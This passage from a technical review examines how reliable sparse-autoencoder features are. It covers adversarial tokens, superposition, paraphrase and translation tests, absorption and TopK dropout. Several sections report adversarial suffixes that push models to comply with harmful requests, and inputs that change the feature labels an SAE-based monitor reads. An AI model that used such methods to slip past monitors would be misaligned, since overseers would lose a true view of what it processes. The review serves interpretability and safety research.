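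The second missing control is random noise of equal size. An experimenter can measure how far an edit moves the hidden state, move the original state the same distance in random directions, and encode the result. As with the probe, each feature's score depends on one direction, so random noise in 4,096 dimensions typically changes it by only about 1/64 as much as a displacement of the same size aimed straight at that feature. If noise replaces as many features as the adversarial token does, the SAE is fragile to almost any move of that size. If noise does much less damage, the token must be moving the state in particular directions to which the code is sensitive. The noise test can't show whether those directions carry meaning, so it needs to be combined with a check on the text.

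The third control is to train the same probe on the SAE's code. Li and colleagues compare a classifier that detects one concept in the hidden state with a count of every top feature in the code. These measure different things, so the classifier could stay steady while the count changes, even if the SAE had lost nothing important. If a probe on the hidden state keeps working while a probe on the code fails, the encoding has lost the concept or at least made it harder to read. If both keep working, the concept is still in the code, though possibly in different features.

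*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* comes close to this control but uses ordinary changes to prompts instead of adversarial ones. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts, using 1,200 prompts for training and 300 for testing. They froze the classifiers and altered the test prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping them in a different format or making small local edits. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every alteration, although 4.2% to 9.5% of individual decisions changed.

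A classifier's score can stay fairly steady when feature values change because it shifts by Σ w_f δ_f, where δ_f is the change in feature f and w_f is the classifier's weight on it. Large changes in features with little weight barely affect the score, and changes in heavily weighted features can cancel out. Wrong decisions were often due to a few features. Mei and Ma selected about 20 features per prompt that responded consistently to a given kind of alteration. Restoring only those features to their original values inside the classifier reversed about 72% of the errors in both models.

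These error rates can't be compared directly with the 0 to 4.5 points for hidden states, because the edits, the models and the definition of an error all differ. But they do weaken the argument that the SAE is at fault because the probe on hidden states held steady while the feature overlap collapsed. A classifier on the SAE's code can also hold fairly steady while individual features change. In other cases the code may lose information, as in Balogh's negation test on Qwen 2.5, where a probe did worse on the code than on the hidden state.

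### Interference between features that share dimensions

One theory explains why some directions should be so much more damaging than noise. Under superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose the hidden state is a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length 1 and weighted by an activation a_i. Reading off feature j by projecting onto its direction gives

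v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The second term is interference from the other features. On normal inputs it stays small, because few features are active at once and each overlaps only slightly with feature j. An adversary can look for an input that makes it large. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j had gone from absent to fully active. With negative overlaps, the same increases make a feature that is present look absent.

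Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when each one is present less often, so they varied this frequency across 30 networks to control superposition. They then measured how much an adversarial input worsened each network's reconstruction, relative to a network without superposition. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

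That figure comes from adversarial inputs computed directly from each network's weights. With a more conventional search, vulnerability also rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. So vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. Gorton and Lewis then trained networks to resist adversarial inputs and found that this reduced superposition.

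*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in toy classifiers. When a network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it represented the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial input all failed. In compressed networks, the adversarial changes pointed in almost exactly the directions predicted from the geometry of the features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

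The relationship was weaker in image classifiers. In vision transformers sorting pictures into ten classes, interference predicted the pattern of an adversarial change with a correlation of 0.89 when the network had to pass everything through two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was also less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that other causes may dominate in networks with spare capacity.

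Nobody can count the true features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as an indirect measure. They trained SAEs on an ordinary version of ResNet18, an image classifier, and on versions trained to resist adversarial images. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. However, robust training may leave simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlapped less. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found a difference in the same direction for a language model. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model than for the standard one. This gap was consistent across three SAE training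 runs, but it is a small basis for a claim about superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also predicted that adversarial images would activate extra features, because disturbing one feature can disturb others. In the last stage of ResNet18, the stronger of two attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The weaker one raised it only to 128, and both had modest effects in earlier layers. These results fit the theory, but other inputs can also increase the number of active features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) counted the features that a small GPT-2 model activated as typos accumulated, and found nearly 30% more when every word contained one. Typos aren't designed to exploit the model, so unfamiliar input alone may account for part of the rise on adversarial images. The same paper found that a language model's answers to exam questions got worse as typos increased.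 In that case the model itself was performing worse, and a change in the autoencoder's active features would accurately reflect that.

If the superposition account is right, the line between a fragile SAE and a fragile model is less sharp than it appears. Features overlap in the model's hidden states, so any readout that takes one direction per feature is exposed to that overlap, however well it is trained. The account also predicts that, in the noise control, random displacements will do far less damage than adversarial ones of the same size. An attacker who can slightly adjust every pixel of an image is well placed to spread small changes over many features, but one who replaces a single token in a text has much less control. Superposition is therefore a plausible cause of the changes that Li and colleagues observed in text, but the experiments don't measure how much of the effect it explains.

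### When the autoencoder becomes part of the model

One result seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) placed a pretrained SAE inside a language model without changing the model's own weights, so that the later layers receive the reconstruction ĥ instead of the hidden state h. They then tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a harmful request to make the model comply.

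A suffix built on the unmodified model often stopped working once the SAE was in place. On Gemma 2 9B, suffixes built and tested on the unmodified model succeeded 77.3% of the time. The table shows how the success rate changed with SAEs of different sparsity at layer 20. Each entry is based on about 218 prompts.

| Average number of active features | Suffix built without SAE, tested with it | Suffix built with SAE, tested without it |
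|---|---|---|
| 310 | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| 138 | 15.6% | 35.8% |
| 68 | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| 36 | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 26.0% |

Fewer suffixes transferred to the model containing the SAE when the SAE was sparser. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trend, but the evidence is weak because success rates were 0.5% at the sparsest settings and 2.3% at the others, a difference of perhaps four prompts. In a separate test on 50 prompts, 34% of the suffixes built without the SAE worked on Llama with it, so the size of the effect on that model is unclear.

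The results depended strongly on the SAE's position in the network. In Gemma, an SAE at layer 5 cut the transfer rate to 0.9%, but the model then complied with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no suffix. An SAE at layer 35 preserved most of the attack, with 51.4% of suffixes still succeeding. Results for transfer between different models were more mixed. For one type of attack, the median success rate was 8.75% between unmodified models and 7.5% when the target contained an SAE, and the confidence intervals overlap. For a second type, the median fell from 15.25% to 8.2%, and the intervals do not quite overlap.

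Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the sparse code acts as a bottleneck. A suffix tuned to the original hidden state may depend on fine details that a short list of features can't reproduce, and a sparser SAE discards more of them. This fits the trend in the table. But any error of similar size might also disrupt a finely tuned suffix, in which case the effect would not be due to the SAE's features specifically. Replacing the reconstruction with the original hidden state plus random noise as large as the reconstruction error would help to distinguish these explanations.

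None of this contradicts the finding that feature readings are fragile, because it concerns what the model does, while the readings concern which labels are active. The four-feature SAE, for example, has decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), so the codes (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both decode to (0.6, 0.8). An auditor comparing the labels would find no feature in common, but later layers would receive the same vector, so the model would behave identically.

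The attackers also have different aims. Li and colleagues search for a token that changes the SAE's code, regardless of how the model then behaves. In the transfer experiments, the attacker searches for a suffix that changes the output of a model without an SAE, then tests it on a model with one. An attacker who knows about the SAE can design the attack to account for it. Saiyed and colleagues report that one type of attack, when built directly against models containing an SAE, had a median success rate of 19%, compared with 55% for the unmodified models. However, one of their captions says the same two medians are for transferred suffixes.

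Their feature measurements are also compatible with unstable readings. The sets of features activated by suffixes built on different models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Adversarial strings therefore change the SAE's code in a recognisable way even when they fail to change what the model does. An inserted SAE may stop the model from complying with a request while a monitor that reads the SAE's labels still receives an altered description of the request.

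## Whether features follow meaning across similar texts, paraphrases and languages

Adversarial edits show how far a code can change when someone searches for the worst possible token. Most writers aren't trying to manipulate features, but they express the same idea in different words or languages. For their texts, the useful measure is how often, on average, a feature fires when its concept is reworded or translated.

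### New texts of the same kind

Tian and colleagues estimate a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples, in four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and keep 15 places where the feature fires, including its ten strongest activations. Each snippet includes the ten tokens before the activating token and the ten after it.
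2. **Write new texts.** GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten more. The prompt tells it to keep what the examples share and to vary only what varies among them.
3. **Test the feature.** They run the new texts through the model and the SAE and check whether the feature fires.
4. **Compute the score.** Sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which the feature fires.

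The model that writes the new texts is not given a label for the feature. If it were, and the feature stayed off, the test could not show whether the feature had missed its concept or the label was wrong. For example, one feature fires on the word "resource" in code and programming questions. A model given only the label "resources" might write about mining or school budgets, and the feature would correctly stay off. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

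Tian and colleagues ran their main test on an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. They sampled 10,000 features and kept each one that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of its examples after they were cut short. This left 2,061 features. Of these, 1,347 also scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, meaning their labels predicted their activations well.

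| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1%, or about 1 in 16 |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7%, or about 1 in 59 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. That is true in absolute numbers, but about 94% of the well-labelled features fired on more than half of their new texts, so serious failure is uncommon among features that pass the filters. The failures still matter because they cannot be identified from the label or its score. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

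With only ten texts per feature, some low scores will be due to chance. If every feature fired on 80% of similar texts, about 44 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less by chance, but probably none would score 0.2 or less. The 23 are therefore stronger evidence than the 82. This calculation assumes the ten texts are independent, which is doubtful because one query produced all ten, and a single misreading of the examples could spoil them all.

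About 30% of the texts were also flawed because the token meant to activate the feature came after five or fewer other tokens. This gave the model little context, and these texts failed more often. Eight well-labelled features never fired on any new text, and Tian and colleagues suspect this flaw in three of those cases. If the same proportion held for all 82 low-scoring features, which nobody has checked, about 51 of the low scores (3.8%) would not be due to the flaw.

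The filters probably push the failure rate the other way. They removed 79% of the sampled features, including every feature too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens. A feature for an unusual kind of harmful request could easily be among them. The truncation filter also has a large effect. Across 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.98 after this filter, which implies roughly 0.55 for the features it removed. Excluding them is defensible because a feature that needs a long passage of context can't be judged on a short snippet. But the 6.1% applies only to common features that respond to short contexts, and the rate for the others is unknown.

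A feature may also be correct to stay off if the new text does not resemble the examples. To check this, human judges rated 102 texts against a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. A four-point gap could easily occur by chance in samples this small, so poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain most of the failures.

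The judges can't rule out that a feature tracks something narrower than a reader notices. For example, a feature might respond only to recipes from one website, while the examples look like recipes in general. It would respond consistently to that website's recipes, but an auditor who took it for a general recipe feature would miss recipes from elsewhere.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider. The Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. The truncation filter removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. If the removed features were less sensitive here too, the unfiltered decline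 is steeper. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. The next section considers whether width or the number of active features causes the decline.

### Features that leave their exceptions to others

Absorption, described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is one well-understood cause of missed concepts. For example, a "mathematics" feature might fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because a more specific "algebra" feature fires there instead.

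Sparsity favours this arrangement. Suppose a model has a direction p for mathematics and a direction c for algebra, both of length 1 and at right angles. A geometry text has the hidden state p, and an algebra text has p + c. The obvious SAE has one feature for p and one for c, and both fire on the algebra text with an activation of 1. A second SAE keeps the feature for p but replaces the one for c with a feature in the direction (p + c)/√2. That feature alone reconstructs the algebra text's hidden state exactly, with an activation of √2, so one feature is active instead of two and the total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct both texts perfectly, so a penalty on the number of active features or on their total activation favours the second. In a TopK SAE, the second arrangement frees a slot for another feature.

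The saving depends on the mathematics feature staying off for the algebra text. Its encoder can learn this by using the direction p − c, which gives a score of 1 on the geometry text and 1 − 1 = 0 on the algebra text. If a fifth of mathematical texts concern algebra, the feature misses a fifth of the texts it should detect.

Measuring absorption requires knowing every case in which a feature should fire, so Chanin and colleagues used the task of identifying the first letter of each token in the vocabulary, where every answer is known. To separate absorption from feature splitting, in which a concept divides cleanly between two or more features, they trained classifiers limited to k features and counted a split when allowing one more feature made the classifier markedly better. In one case, the letter L needed two features while N needed only one. They looked for absorption only after finding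 these splits, so that a split concept did not count as a missed one.

Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption, just as they showed lower sensitivity. No width or sparsity they tried solved the problem, which they regard as a basic consequence of rewarding sparsity when concepts occur together. The shared trends do not establish that absorption causes most low sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues did not sort their failures by cause.

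Their method may overlook much of the absorption. The examples for the mathematics feature contain no algebra, and GPT-4.1-mini is instructed not to introduce kinds of variation that the examples lack, so it will tend to write about geometry and calculus, and the feature will score well. The method can catch absorption when the exceptions look arbitrary, such as a few particular words beginning with S, because new texts will sometimes include them. But finding exceptions that form a recognisable topic requires a definition of the concept that does not come from the feature's own examples.

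### One meaning in four written forms

Translation supplies such a definition because a sentence's content stays fixed while its surface form changes. Karne built his study around Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Because a fixed table converts one script to the other without loss, he could change the script alone. He could also change the language or the wording by adding English and Russian versions.

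The 300 sentences come from news, educational and travel texts. Each exists in English and in professional translations into Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. For each of these four versions there is an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, which makes 3,600 texts. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in each of 62 layers. The SAEs had 16,384 features and used JumpReLU.

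The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across layers. The last column shows approximately how many features two texts would share at each average if both had about 22 active features, as texts did at layer 31.

| What changes | Texts compared | Jaccard | Shared, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
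| Language | Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

Switching a Serbian sentence between Latin and Cyrillic script changes the sparse code less than rewording an English sentence does. Tokenization explains little of the loss of overlap between scripts. The Cyrillic versions used about 15% more tokens than the Latin ones, but the difference in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The paraphrase result may slightly overstate how well the code survives rewording, because the prompt for the paraphrases required names, numbers and technical terms to stay unchanged.

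When only the meaning is shared, the overlap peaks at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers. Some of the remaining change is appropriate, since a feature for Cyrillic letters should switch off in English. The same ordering appeared in smaller Gemma models, in SAEs with 262,000 features, and in Llama 3.1 8B. Overlap was lower throughout in Llama, averaging 0.48 when the script changed.

Karne then tested individual features. He selected those that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share neither script nor wording. A language model discarded any whose label on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, described surface form or a particular language. The remaining features had good evidence of tracking content. For each one, he checked whether it also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not.

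| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, averaged over the two scripts. This was about four times the English rate, which is the largest gap, and about twice the Russian rate. At layer 16, the Serbian rate was 1.4 times the English rate. Between these layers, the English rate halved while the Serbian rate rose by less than half, so the change in English contributed more to the higher ratio.

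The selection also favours English and Russian. Every feature in the pool had fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and the tests in those languages use rewordings of the same two texts. Features did not have to fire on Serbian to be selected, so Karne treats the measured gap between languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the Serbian scripts is free of this bias. At layer 16 the two miss rates were indistinguishable, but at layer 53 features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Because the language, wording and meaning are identical in both scripts, this is the study's cleanest evidence that a content feature can depend on how its content is written.

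Karne suggests that features work best on the forms that the model saw most in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in recent web crawls, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian web use leans towards Latin script. The miss rates rise in that order. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the training data. The design also does not show whether the misses come from the model or the SAE. Gemma may represent a Serbian Cyrillic sentence less fully, or it may represent the sentence well but in a form that the SAE handles badly. A linear probe for the same concepts, trained on the hidden states, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

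The test is also limited because it measures features only at the last token. If a feature for musical instruments fired on the word for "violin" in the middle of a sentence but was off by the end, the test would count a miss. Word order differs between languages, so the words just before the last token differ too. A monitor that checked every token would probably miss less than these figures suggest, though the difference may vary by language.

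### How a set can carry meaning while its labels overclaim

Karne found that the set of active features can be used to match an English sentence to its Russian translation, even though individual features with sensible labels often fail to fire on a translation. Both findings can be true because the set combines many unreliable signals.

Suppose that each text has 22 active features and that each feature has a 56% chance of reappearing in a translation, equivalent to a Jaccard overlap of 0.39. For an unrelated text, the chance is 23%, equivalent to an overlap of 0.13. On average, a translation then shares about 12 features with the original, and an unrelated text shares about five. If features reappear independently, a rule that calls two texts equivalent when they share at least nine features would be right about 95% of the time for both kinds of pair. Any single feature, however, would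 be missing from 44% of translations. Real features are not independent, so the rule's actual accuracy would differ, but combining features still helps unless their failures all coincide.

A label describes a single feature, so it doesn't get this benefit. The content features in the second half of the study did better than the 56% in this example because Karne selected them for firing in two languages. At layer 53 they fired on about 70% of the Serbian versions and on only 4–5% of unrelated Serbian sentences. They clearly respond to content, but a label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't show that the response is weaker in some languages than in others.

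Some of the labels were wrong. Karne inspected 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A feature labelled "musical instruments" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about how to move a violin bow, which is a real miss because the sentence fits the label. A feature labelled "policy and government" missed a sentence about paying for flood-proof houses, better water management and crop diversification. It had fired on the English and Russian versions, so it must respond to something broader than its label, or to something else.

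The miss rates therefore measure how often a feature that fired on a sentence in English and Russian fails to fire on it in Serbian, not how often a feature misses the concept named in its label. Karne got statistically indistinguishable results without filtering by label, so the gap between languages does not depend on the labels. In the hand check, Karne found the familiar problem of labels that fit only a feature's top examples, but he was the only annotator and could see which script each feature had missed.

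It is also possible that when one feature fails to fire, another fires in its place, as in absorption. Karne notes that a more general feature might fire when a specific one does not, but did not examine which features replaced those that dropped out.

### When a shared feature does different work

Even when the same feature fires in two languages, the model may use it differently in each. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model primary-school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, kept only those it solved correctly in all six languages, and trained TopK SAEs on its hidden states while it reasoned.

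The share of the 128 active features that two languages had in common varied widely between models. It was 87–96% in Gemma 3 4B, 1–17% in Phi 3 mini and 4–6% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the two Qwen models it rose from 11–15% in the earlier of the layers studied to 50–62% in the later ones. Results from one family of models, such as most of Karne's, may therefore not hold for another. However, Llama and Phi had only 60 and 63 usable problems, compared with 137 to 202 for the others, so their SAEs had less varied material for learning features common to all six languages.

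To test whether shared features are interchangeable, Bogdanov and Huang took the features active in both languages on the same problem and copied their values from one language's run into the other's. They measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed per feature swapped. If a feature means the same thing in German and Chinese, swapping its values should change the prediction very little.

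They also trained a second set of SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards similar codes for the same problem, whatever the language or the position in the text. This made the codes more alike across languages at nearly every layer. It made the shared features more interchangeable only in some models:

| Model | Layers where the extra loss made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11 of 11 |
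| Qwen3 4B | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 of 16 |

Llama showed the largest gain in similarity, yet fewer than half of its layers benefited, so a higher overlap score after special training is weak evidence that features have come to follow meaning. The extra loss may have encouraged a shortcut, since it treats every token of a solution as equivalent to every other token of the same problem. An SAE can satisfy this loss with features that identify the problem but don't represent any step of the reasoning. Some of the controls are consistent with such a shortcut. Copying values from a different problem was more disruptive than copying from the same problem in every check on the new SAEs, but in only 71% of the checks on the ordinary ones.

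Karne found an overlap of 0.39 between English and Russian, which shows that some of the same features fire in both languages. He did not run a comparable intervention, so his result doesn't show whether the model uses those features in the same way.

### Changing one attribute of a picture

It is hard to change only one property of a text, but image editing comes closer to doing this. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, by altering a single annotated attribute and checking whether the features matched to that attribute responded.

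They began with real photographs whose contents people had labelled. One collection shows birds, with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other shows everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, a program picks the feature whose activity best agrees with the labels. It then sets aside the images that this feature accounts for and repeats the process on the rest, picking at most three features in total. The attribute counts as detected if any of these features fires. This test is more lenient to SAEs than one that allows a single feature per concept, because a concept split between features, or partly absorbed by one of them, can still pass.

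An image generator then produced the edited pictures. For birds, it replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, and was meant to keep the pose and background. For scenes, it removed every instance of one object. A classifier and human reviewers checked the results, leaving 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

The score rewards features that switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears:

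score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add and Δ_rem are the average changes in detection for the added and removed attributes, respectively. Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into spotted ones. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 pairs and off in five, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "solid" features switch off in 50 pairs and on in ten, Δ_rem is −0.40. Subtracting Δ_rem from Δ_add gives a score of 0.95, out of a possible 2. For scenes, where objects only disappear, Δ_add is zero and the maximum score is 1.

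Klotz and colleagues tested their metric on an untrained SAE and on random activations, both of which should score poorly. Both scores dropped to near zero. An existing measure of monosemanticity, based on how similar a feature's top-activating images are, barely distinguished these cases from trained SAEs. The same problem is familiar from text, where coherent top examples are weak evidence that a feature tracks a concept.

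The edits also exposed features that agreed with the annotations for the wrong reason. As TopK SAEs on CLIP grew from 128 to 2,048 features, their agreement with the bird annotations rose, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, the program could find some that happened to occur alongside an attribute without depending on it. The four top images for one feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one contained no ball. Features matched to orange upper parts fired on birds with orange underparts.

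On everyday scenes, three of the four SAE designs responded less well at the largest sizes, but Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, kept improving up to 2,048 features. The declines were milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Their largest dictionary has 4,096 features, about as many as the smallest SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied, so the two studies agree only on the direction of the effect, not on a particular width.

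A linear classifier trained on CLIP's own representation matched the bird annotations much better than the SAE features did. CLIP's representation therefore contains information about these attributes that small groups of SAE features fail to isolate, so much of the mismatch in this case comes from the SAE.

A feature should also stay the same when its attribute does not change. Klotz and colleagues counted how often an edit switched detection of an unedited attribute on or off. This happened in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. They consider this low, but it means that about one in five readings for unedited attributes changed in the bird images. Some of these changes may be correct, because a new breast colour can alter how a person would describe the underparts as a whole. A blind recheck also rejected about 10% of the bird edits that the classifier had passed as clean. The study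 has no baseline, such as an edit meant to change nothing, to separate these cases from instability in the SAE.

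## Why features drop out at the selection cutoff, and how training can reduce it

A TopK SAE turns continuous scores into an all-or-nothing choice, so a feature can switch off after a rewording that barely changed the hidden state. Suppose an SAE with k = 2 gives three features the scores 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50. The first two are active, and the code is (0.90, 0.51, 0). A change of wording then raises the third score by 0.02 and leaves the others alone. The third feature takes the second one's place, and the code becomes (0.90, 0, 0.52). The two codes share one of their two active features, so the overlap ratio is 0.5. The code has moved by

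√(0.51² + 0.52²) ≈ 0.73

which is 36 times the change in the score. An auditor no longer sees the second feature's label, although that feature scores exactly what it did before.

The reconstruction ĥ also moves by 0.73 if the second and third features have decoder directions at right angles, but by only 0.23 if those directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Training on reconstruction loss therefore does little to prevent swaps between features with similar directions, even when their labels differ.

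### Distance from the cutoff

Huang and colleagues tested how much this happens in trained TopK SAEs, using two distances. The top-k margin of an input is the gap between its kth and (k + 1)th highest scores, which is 0.01 in the example. An input counts as near-cutoff if this gap is below 0.01. The active margin of an active feature is its score minus the highest unselected score. In the example, this is 0.40 for the first feature and 0.01 for the second.

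If a paraphrase changes a feature's margin m by an amount η, the feature drops out when η is below −m. If these changes are roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(dropout) = Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, a feature with a margin of 0.1 would drop out 42% of the time, and one with a margin of 1 only 2% of the time.

The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 and SAEs trained on 10 million tokens. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase 150 texts, checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and used 148 pairs for evaluation. Active margin predicted which features dropped out. The AUROC was 0.728, meaning that a randomly chosen feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen feature that survived 72.8% of the time. At six other layers, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850. When they sorted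 cases into eight equal groups by margin, the dropout rate fell steadily from 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff to 0.6% in the farthest.

Those group rates probably overstate the effect. Rates that steep would give an AUROC of about 0.90, so the AUROC of 0.728 must have been computed on different cases. The eight groups hold 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs that passed review. Since k was also 128, the groups seem to include every feature in the top k, even those with negative scores. Those features were never active, because these SAEs apply a ReLU after selecting the top k. The AUROC of 0.728 is the safer guide, and it leaves much of the dropout unexplained.

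Because of the ReLU, a feature can drop out either when k others outscore it or when its own score falls to zero or below. Huang and colleagues note that when k is large, the kth highest score is often negative. Every feature with a positive score then stays active, so no feature displaces another. They define the two ways of dropping out separately, but their results don't show how common each one is.

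### The active budget and the average

Huang and colleagues grouped features by how often they fire to see which are most at risk. Rare features fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, medium ones on 5% to 50%, and common ones on at least half. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32 to 0.585 in one with 12,288 features and k = 128, while that of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956.

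Both width and active budget had changed, so the next experiment varied them independently. It trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three budgets. The table shows results averaged over the widths.

| Active budget k | Rare-feature sensitivity | Near-cutoff inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Averaged over budgets, the three widths scored 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570, with no trend. Reconstruction improved as k rose, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing k by reconstruction alone would therefore select the setting with the lowest rare-feature sensitivity.

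Raising the budget k puts more scores close to the cutoff, because high scores are spread out, low ones are close together, and a larger k moves the cutoff down among the low ones. In the grouped data, the top eighth of places had margins from 4.47 to 62.3, while the places in the bottom eighth, nearest the cutoff, were all within 0.156 of it.

The average can fall as k rises without individual features becoming less reliable. For any fixed set of scores, raising k lowers the cutoff and widens the margin of every feature that was already active. With k = 3, the second feature in the opening example would have stayed active. But a larger k also admits weakly scoring features, which lower the average. Huang and colleagues trained each SAE separately, so the scores also differ, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall comes from newly admitted weak activations. If most of it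 does, a large k poses little risk to an auditor who reads only strong activations.

Several details limit what the sensitivity figures say about rare features in particular:

- Medium features lost as much as rare ones when width and budget grew together, falling from 0.683 to 0.617. Only the common group held up, and in the larger SAE it contained 24 features.
- Of that SAE's 11,892 features that ever fired, 8,758 fired on less than 0.5% of activations and fell outside all three groups. Features for narrow topics, which are a main reason to train a wide SAE, are likely to be among them.
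- The SAEs learned from single tokens, but the test averaged the hidden states of a whole text and encoded the average. This seems to make rare features far less rare. In a control with paraphrases of unrelated texts, rare features active on the source text were still active 45% of the time.

The main comparison gives a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.585 for the widest SAE with k = 128, but an appendix table gives 0.454 for what should be the same evaluation. The averages in the crossed experiment fit the lower figure. If 0.585 were correct, sensitivity at the two smaller values of k would have to average 0.56 at that width, so it would not fall as k increases.

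### Squaring this with the finding on width

Tian and colleagues reported nearly the reverse. They found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider but, at a fixed width, rose with the number of active features.

The disagreement about width is mostly one of range. Tian and colleagues saw their clearest decline between 65,000 and a million features, whereas the crossed experiment stopped at 12,288. On smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, their average was 0.984 at about 4,000 features and 0.982 at about 16,000, so over roughly the range that both studies cover, neither found much effect. (Those averages exclude features that failed on their own shortened examples. With these included, sensitivity fell from 0.918 to 0.875.)

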